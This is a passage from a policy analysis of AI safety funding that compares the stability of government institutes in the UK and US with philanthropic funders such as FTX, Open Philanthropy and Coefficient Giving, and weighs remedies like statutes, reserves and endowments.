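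Smith Arrillaga (2026), in *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough*, puts foundations' assets at $1.8 trillion and argues that they should do more for nonprofits in trouble. Aid fell by about $50 billion in 2025, which is 2.8% of those assets. But if private foundations paid out another 2.8% each year on top of the required 5% or so, their endowments would run out in about 20 years, by Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb.

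The shortage extends well beyond foreign aid. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 69% of nonprofits reported cuts in public funding, private funding or both in 2025, and 46% of nonprofit leaders feared their organizations would have to close or merge. Collins and colleagues campaign for stricter rules on philanthropy, and the 69% figure doesn't separate public from private cuts. Still, the survey suggests that an AI safety group looking for a new funder in 2026 had a lot of competition from outside its own field.

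The opposite risk is what economists call crowding out, where one funder pulls back because another has arrived. Donors who care only about the total amount of safety research have a reason to leave when a government starts paying for it, but those who want outside scrutiny of governments and companies don't, because a state institute can't provide it. Philanthropic commitments to AI safety rose after governments opened their institutes, so whatever led donors to give more outweighed any crowding out.

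Governments can withdraw for the same reason. In 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's budget for university computer science fell 43%, from $214 million to $123 million. Babina and colleagues note that the government cited increased corporate funding for university research as one reason for the cut. A finance minister looking for savings could make the same argument about AI safety by pointing to the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, even if the foundation had funded none of the research the minister wanted to cut.

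## The two records compared, and what combining them achieves

Government institutes and private grantees have both had bad years since 2022, but for different reasons. The table lists the main setbacks and the two largest increases in funding for safety work.

| Event | Source | Money lost or gained | Notice | Time to recover | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX collapses, November 2022 | Philanthropic | All future grants from a fund that had awarded probably about $160 million | About a day | Most of a year for Lightcone; the fund never returned | Money |
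| Open Philanthropy pauses and raises its bar, November 2022 | Philanthropic | Total giving rose, but about 45% of recent longtermist spending fell below the new bar | None for the pause | Six or seven weeks for the pause | Money, for some grantees |
| Good Ventures leaves several areas, June 2024 | Philanthropic | Less than 5% of its annual giving | Some, length unpublished | Gaps remained after a year | Money, for some grantees |
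| Labour shelves computing projects, summer 2024 | Public | £1.3 billion lost | None known | Partly, within a year | Money |
| US center gets a new name and purpose, 2025 | Public | None | None known | Not reversed | Mission and leadership |
| UK institute's settlement, 2025 | Public | 9% cut, from £66 million to £60 million a year | About five months | Extra money announced a year later | Money |
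| US center loses two directors and stops publishing, April–July 2026 | Public | None | None known | Neither problem solved by November | Leadership and output |
| US center's loan period ends, September 2026 | Public | About a third of its working budget | Known when the loan began | No replacement known | Money |
| UK institute gets extra funding, October 2026 | Public | £120 million gained, over an unstated period | – | – | Money |
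| Coefficient Giving expands, 2024–2026 | Philanthropic | Yearly commitments rise from $168 million to more than $1 billion | – | – | Money |

Every philanthropic event in the table changed someone's funding. The worst government events did not change the appropriation, but they changed who ran the US center, its purpose and what it could publish. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because outsiders see only another grant when a foundation steers a grantee toward different work at renewal. A government that redirects an institute usually has to announce the change or answer questions about it.

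The computing cut was the largest in the table, but ministers reversed part of it within about a year. Civil Service World reports that the June 2025 spending review funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, which Labour had refused to enlarge the previous summer. The AI Security Institute now advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing.

### Applying the three measures

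Few funders have published comparable yearly figures. The longest series covers only five years, and the figures for four of those years were still plans when the government published them.

| Series | Largest yearly fall | Drawdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center's appropriation, fiscal 2024–2026 | 0% | 0% | No cut |
| US center's appropriation plus loan, fiscal 2025–2027 | About a third, if nothing replaces the loan | About a third | Known when the loan began |
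| UK institute's budget, 2025–26 to 2029–30, without the extra £120 million | 9% | 9% | About five months |
| Open Philanthropy's total grants, 2021–2023 | No fall | No fall | No cut |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2024–2026 | No fall | No fall | No cut |
| FTX Future Fund's awards, 2022–2023 | 100% | 100% | About a day |

Private funders are at both ends of this table, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about philanthropy. The rows also measure different things: a spending ceiling for the US center, a plan for the UK institute, and promises of future payments for Coefficient Giving.

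Even a government's spending can differ noticeably from its budget. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits British public spending, found that the UK institute's parent department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. That underspend was around 5% of the department's budget, compared with the institute's 9% cut.

The stability measures can't be calculated for AI safety as a whole because nobody publishes a yearly series of payments for the field. Older fields have better data, but those data don't show that either government or philanthropic funding is more stable. Giving by US foundations fell about 2% in the worst year after the 2008 crash, while public funding fell 5% in the worst recent year for US medical research and 23% in the worst recent year for foreign aid.

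Output is easier to count. The UK institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, and DSIT puts the number at more than 30 in its annual report for 2025–26. The US center had published several evaluations but published none after June 2026. Measured by publications, its drawdown is 100%, even though its appropriation never fell.

### One funder, one country or the whole field

Governments look steadier than philanthropies when funders are compared individually. The largest cut either government has made to its institute's own budget is 9%, or about a third if the expired loan is counted. A grantee of the FTX Future Fund lost everything, and some Good Ventures grantees lost most of their income.

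How government and philanthropic funding compare depends on the country. British public funding has been steady and is now growing. The US appropriation has been just as steady in cash terms, but it pays for so few people that most American safety researchers could never have relied on it. Coefficient Giving's commitments, many of them to American groups, rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

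Public money across the field is very concentrated. The UK institute's £60 million is about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, so the British and American bodies together have about $95 million a year. That total would fall by about 16% if the US center closed and by about 84% if the UK institute did. The British share would drop to about half if Canada's institute were counted and all of the EU AI Office's start-up money were treated as one year's budget.

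Coefficient Giving's $168 million in 2024 was between 22% and 37% of all AI safety philanthropy, by its own rough estimate of the total. Its share is probably much larger now. People often complain that philanthropy depends on a few donors, but the complaint applies at least as well to state institutes, because one British minister's decision could remove most of their money.

### Who can redirect the money, and how fast

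A government can tax a whole economy, so it is a much safer source of funding than a person whose wealth is in one company. But a wide tax base only determines what a government can afford, and it may spend far less. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on its center if it devoted the same share of its budget to it as the UK does to its counterpart. The center's working budget is $15 million, less than 2% of that.

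Tax funding also doesn't stop one official from redirecting the staff it pays for. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials in about April to help manage the center. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to those two officials. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may be a good reason, but three senior staff are a large part of a center that had only 20 to 25 people in 2024, and Congress did not have to approve the move.

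Two donors can redirect a foundation just as easily, as Moskovitz and Tuna did with Good Ventures in 2024. Unlike a government center, which cannot apply to another government, a nonprofit that loses Good Ventures' funding can apply to Longview Philanthropy or ask the public for money, though it may not succeed.

In Britain, contracts limit how much ministers can redirect. The National Audit Office found that DSIT had already committed 34% of its 2025–26 to 2028–29 allocation to long-term contracts it could not cancel. This protects the contract holders, but any savings have to come from the other two-thirds. An institute that spends mostly on staff and research is probably in the part that ministers can cut.

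How quickly funding is approved seems to depend more on how many people have to agree than on whether the money is public or private. Coefficient Giving can approve a large grant in under two weeks, and British ministers announced extra money about as quickly after the PHP emergency, but the US center has to wait for Congress.

Security incidents have helped the British institute more than the American center. After Anthropic released its Mythos model, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks, according to the Institute for Progress. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical American infrastructure still had no access to the model. The center's appropriation did not rise as a result of these events.

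An incident could also hurt an institute that had tested the model involved. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, and had used it to identify risks. No government is known to have cut an AI institute for missing a danger, but the institutes are only three years old.

### Where one source could replace the other

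Neither governments nor philanthropists have done much to replace the other's losses. The British taskforce came five months after FTX failed, but ministers created it for their own purposes and it didn't take over the stranded grants. A researcher in the same position today could apply to the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK government. Its backers include the nonprofit Halcyon Futures and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. A grantee that turned to the project after losing a private donor might therefore still depend partly on private money.

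Government and philanthropic funders have been much better at supplying each other with tools and ideas. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a set of tests of AI models' hacking ability built at Stanford, and supported LAB-Bench, which tests their knowledge of biology. National institutes have adopted such tests to check models before release. Coefficient Giving also supported Redwood Research's early work on controlling AI models, which researchers at the UK institute have since taken up. The institute, in turn, gives away its testing software, Inspect, so outside researchers don't have to pay to build their own.

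This exchange makes the field more productive without making anyone's funding more secure. A cut in philanthropic funding could leave a government institute with worse tests a few years later, even if the institute's own budget had grown.

Private donors can't replace some government work, however much they spend. Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks draw on knowledge that the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security hold, and some monitoring of foreign AI uses classified intelligence. Early access to new models is less exclusive to governments, because the companies decide who gets it and can give it to a nonprofit.

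Other work needs to be independent of the state. An advocacy group that wants Congress to triple the US center's budget can hardly rely on the center for funding, and a watchdog that criticizes how the police or the army use AI would be unwise to depend on a government grant. When groups like these lose a donor, a ministry is a poor replacement even if it has plenty of money. AI companies are similarly poor funders for groups that investigate them.

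### How much steadier a mix is

An organization with two funders should have a steadier income than one with a single funder, provided the two don't cut at the same time. A standard formula from statistics shows how much steadier:

variance of the mix = w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

Here w is the share of expected income that comes from public money. The letters a and b are the yearly variation of public and philanthropic income, each measured as a standard deviation divided by the average. They show roughly how far a typical year is from the average. The correlation, r, runs from −1, when the two sources always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. The square root of the variance gives the variation of total income.

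Suppose public income varies by 30% a year (a) and philanthropic income by 50% (b). These numbers are invented, since a few years of data are too few to estimate real ones. If r is the correlation between the two, total income is steadiest when the public share is (b² − rab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2rab). The table shows the results for four correlations.

| Correlation | Steadiest public share | Variation at that share | Variation if half is public |
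|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| 0 | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 30% | 36% |

If errors in public and private funding were uncorrelated, an organization expecting $10 million a year would have the most predictable income with about $7.4 million of public money and $2.6 million from donors. In a typical year, the public part would be off by $2.2 million and the private part by $1.3 million. The total would be off by about $2.6 million, because the two errors often partly cancel, compared with $3 million on public money alone.

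At a correlation of 0.5, almost all of that gain disappears, and the variation is 29.8%, compared with 30% for public money alone. At 0.6, the gain disappears completely, and with these numbers any philanthropic money would make the income less steady. An organization might still want that money because it would increase total income.

Public money is far below 74% of AI safety funding. Adding the British and American bodies' $95 million to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion of commitments for 2026 puts the public share at about 9% of the combined total. The comparison is crude because many of those commitments will take years to pay out, and it leaves out other donors and public grants to universities. At 9% public and no correlation, the invented mix would vary by 46%, hardly less than philanthropy alone, so public budgets are currently too small to steady the field's funding, however reliable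 they are.

Adding donors has a similar limit. If four donors gave equal amounts on average and each one's giving varied by 50%, their total would vary by 25% with no correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the total would vary by about 40%, and even with a hundred such donors it would vary by more than 35%. A group funded by twenty Anthropic employees therefore has much less protection than twenty uncorrelated donors would give it.

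Variance also doesn't measure whether a small organization would survive a bad year. Suppose each of two funders has an independent 10% chance of stopping next year. A group funded by only one of them has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. A group funded by both is more likely to face a funding crisis, with a 19% chance of losing at least one funder, but has only a 1% chance of losing both. Having several federal grants protected medical laboratories in the same way, since a late renewal did their workers no measurable harm. So a second funder can be worth having even when the variance formula shows almost no benefit.

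### What would make both sources fall together

A fall in AI shares is the most obvious risk shared by government and philanthropic funding. It would hurt most of the large donors, and it would affect public money by lowering tax receipts and weakening political interest in AI. Neither effect would necessarily force a cut, but a British spending review held after the AI boom had ended would be a bad time for the institute to ask for more. OpenAI might also stop contributing to the Alignment Project.

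If shares fell because AI had turned out to be less capable than investors expected, ministers and donors would probably both lose interest. But a fall caused by a serious AI accident would leave donors with less money while putting governments under pressure to spend more. That would produce the negative correlation in the first row of the table, where mixing government and philanthropic funding helps most.

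A hostile government could also damage both sources, regardless of share prices. The White House can give the US center new instructions in the same month that the Justice Department investigates a foundation. In that situation, a foreign funder would help an American nonprofit more than a second American funder would.

Government and philanthropic support for AI safety have not consistently moved together. In 2025, the US center lost its leaders and its original mission while Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments. In 2026, security incidents pushed up British funding, and Coefficient Giving sped up its grants as models grew more capable. If alarm about AI drives both kinds of support, both could fall after a few quiet years. Donors might also step in when a government leaves, but nobody has yet shown this happening on a large scale in AI safety.

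### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies are open only to a public body and others only to a nonprofit.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Risk it removes | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Public bodies | Closure or a new mission on one official's decision | Small appropriations, weak leadership |
| NIST foundation | The US center | Slow hiring, and waiting for Congress to pay for extra projects | Political control, dependence on donors |
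| Multi-year grants | Nonprofits and universities | A renewal decision every year | A sudden end when the grant expires |
| Reserves | Nonprofits | Late payments and short gaps | A permanent loss of income |
| Endowment | Nonprofits and universities | A donor's change of priorities | A fall in the value of the investments |

The House bill to put the US center into law would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023, according to Roll Call. If the bill passed, a commerce secretary could no longer change the name alone. To protect the center's output, Congress would have to add a duty to publish test results, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it. In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in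 July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

The EPIC Act, introduced in the previous Congress and again in this one, would create a NIST foundation. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects, and bring in experts while the center waited for an appropriation, which would have been useful in early 2024. But it would also make part of a public program depend on private donors' finances. If AI companies became the main donors, the center would have the same conflict of interest as the Alignment Project, and its funding from the foundation would shrink when the companies' share prices fell. A limit on company contributions would help with both problems.

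Multi-year grants give researchers time to finish a project and the funder time to warn them about a cut. They work best when their end dates are spread out. A group funded by three equal three-year grants could lose a third of its income at a time if they expire in different years, or all of it at once if they expire together. Even a multi-year grant can end early if the funder runs out of money, as happened to JEHT's grantees after Madoff's fraud.

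A nonprofit that spends $4 million a year needs $2 million in reserve to cover six months. Six months of reserves would have covered Open Philanthropy's pause in 2022 and the usual wait for a decision afterward, but not Lightcone's crisis, which lasted most of a year. Reserves are the cheapest remedy for late funding, but donors often dislike paying for them because idle cash produces no research. US agencies can seldom build reserves because their appropriations normally expire each year.

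Endowments are by far the most expensive remedy. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution would provide $6.4 million a year as an endowment paying out 4% annually, or $40 million a year if spent over four years. A funder who expects the next few years to decide how AI turns out has good reason to prefer the faster spending. An endowment also keeps an organization going after its research has stopped being useful, and the donor can't do much about it once the money has been handed over.
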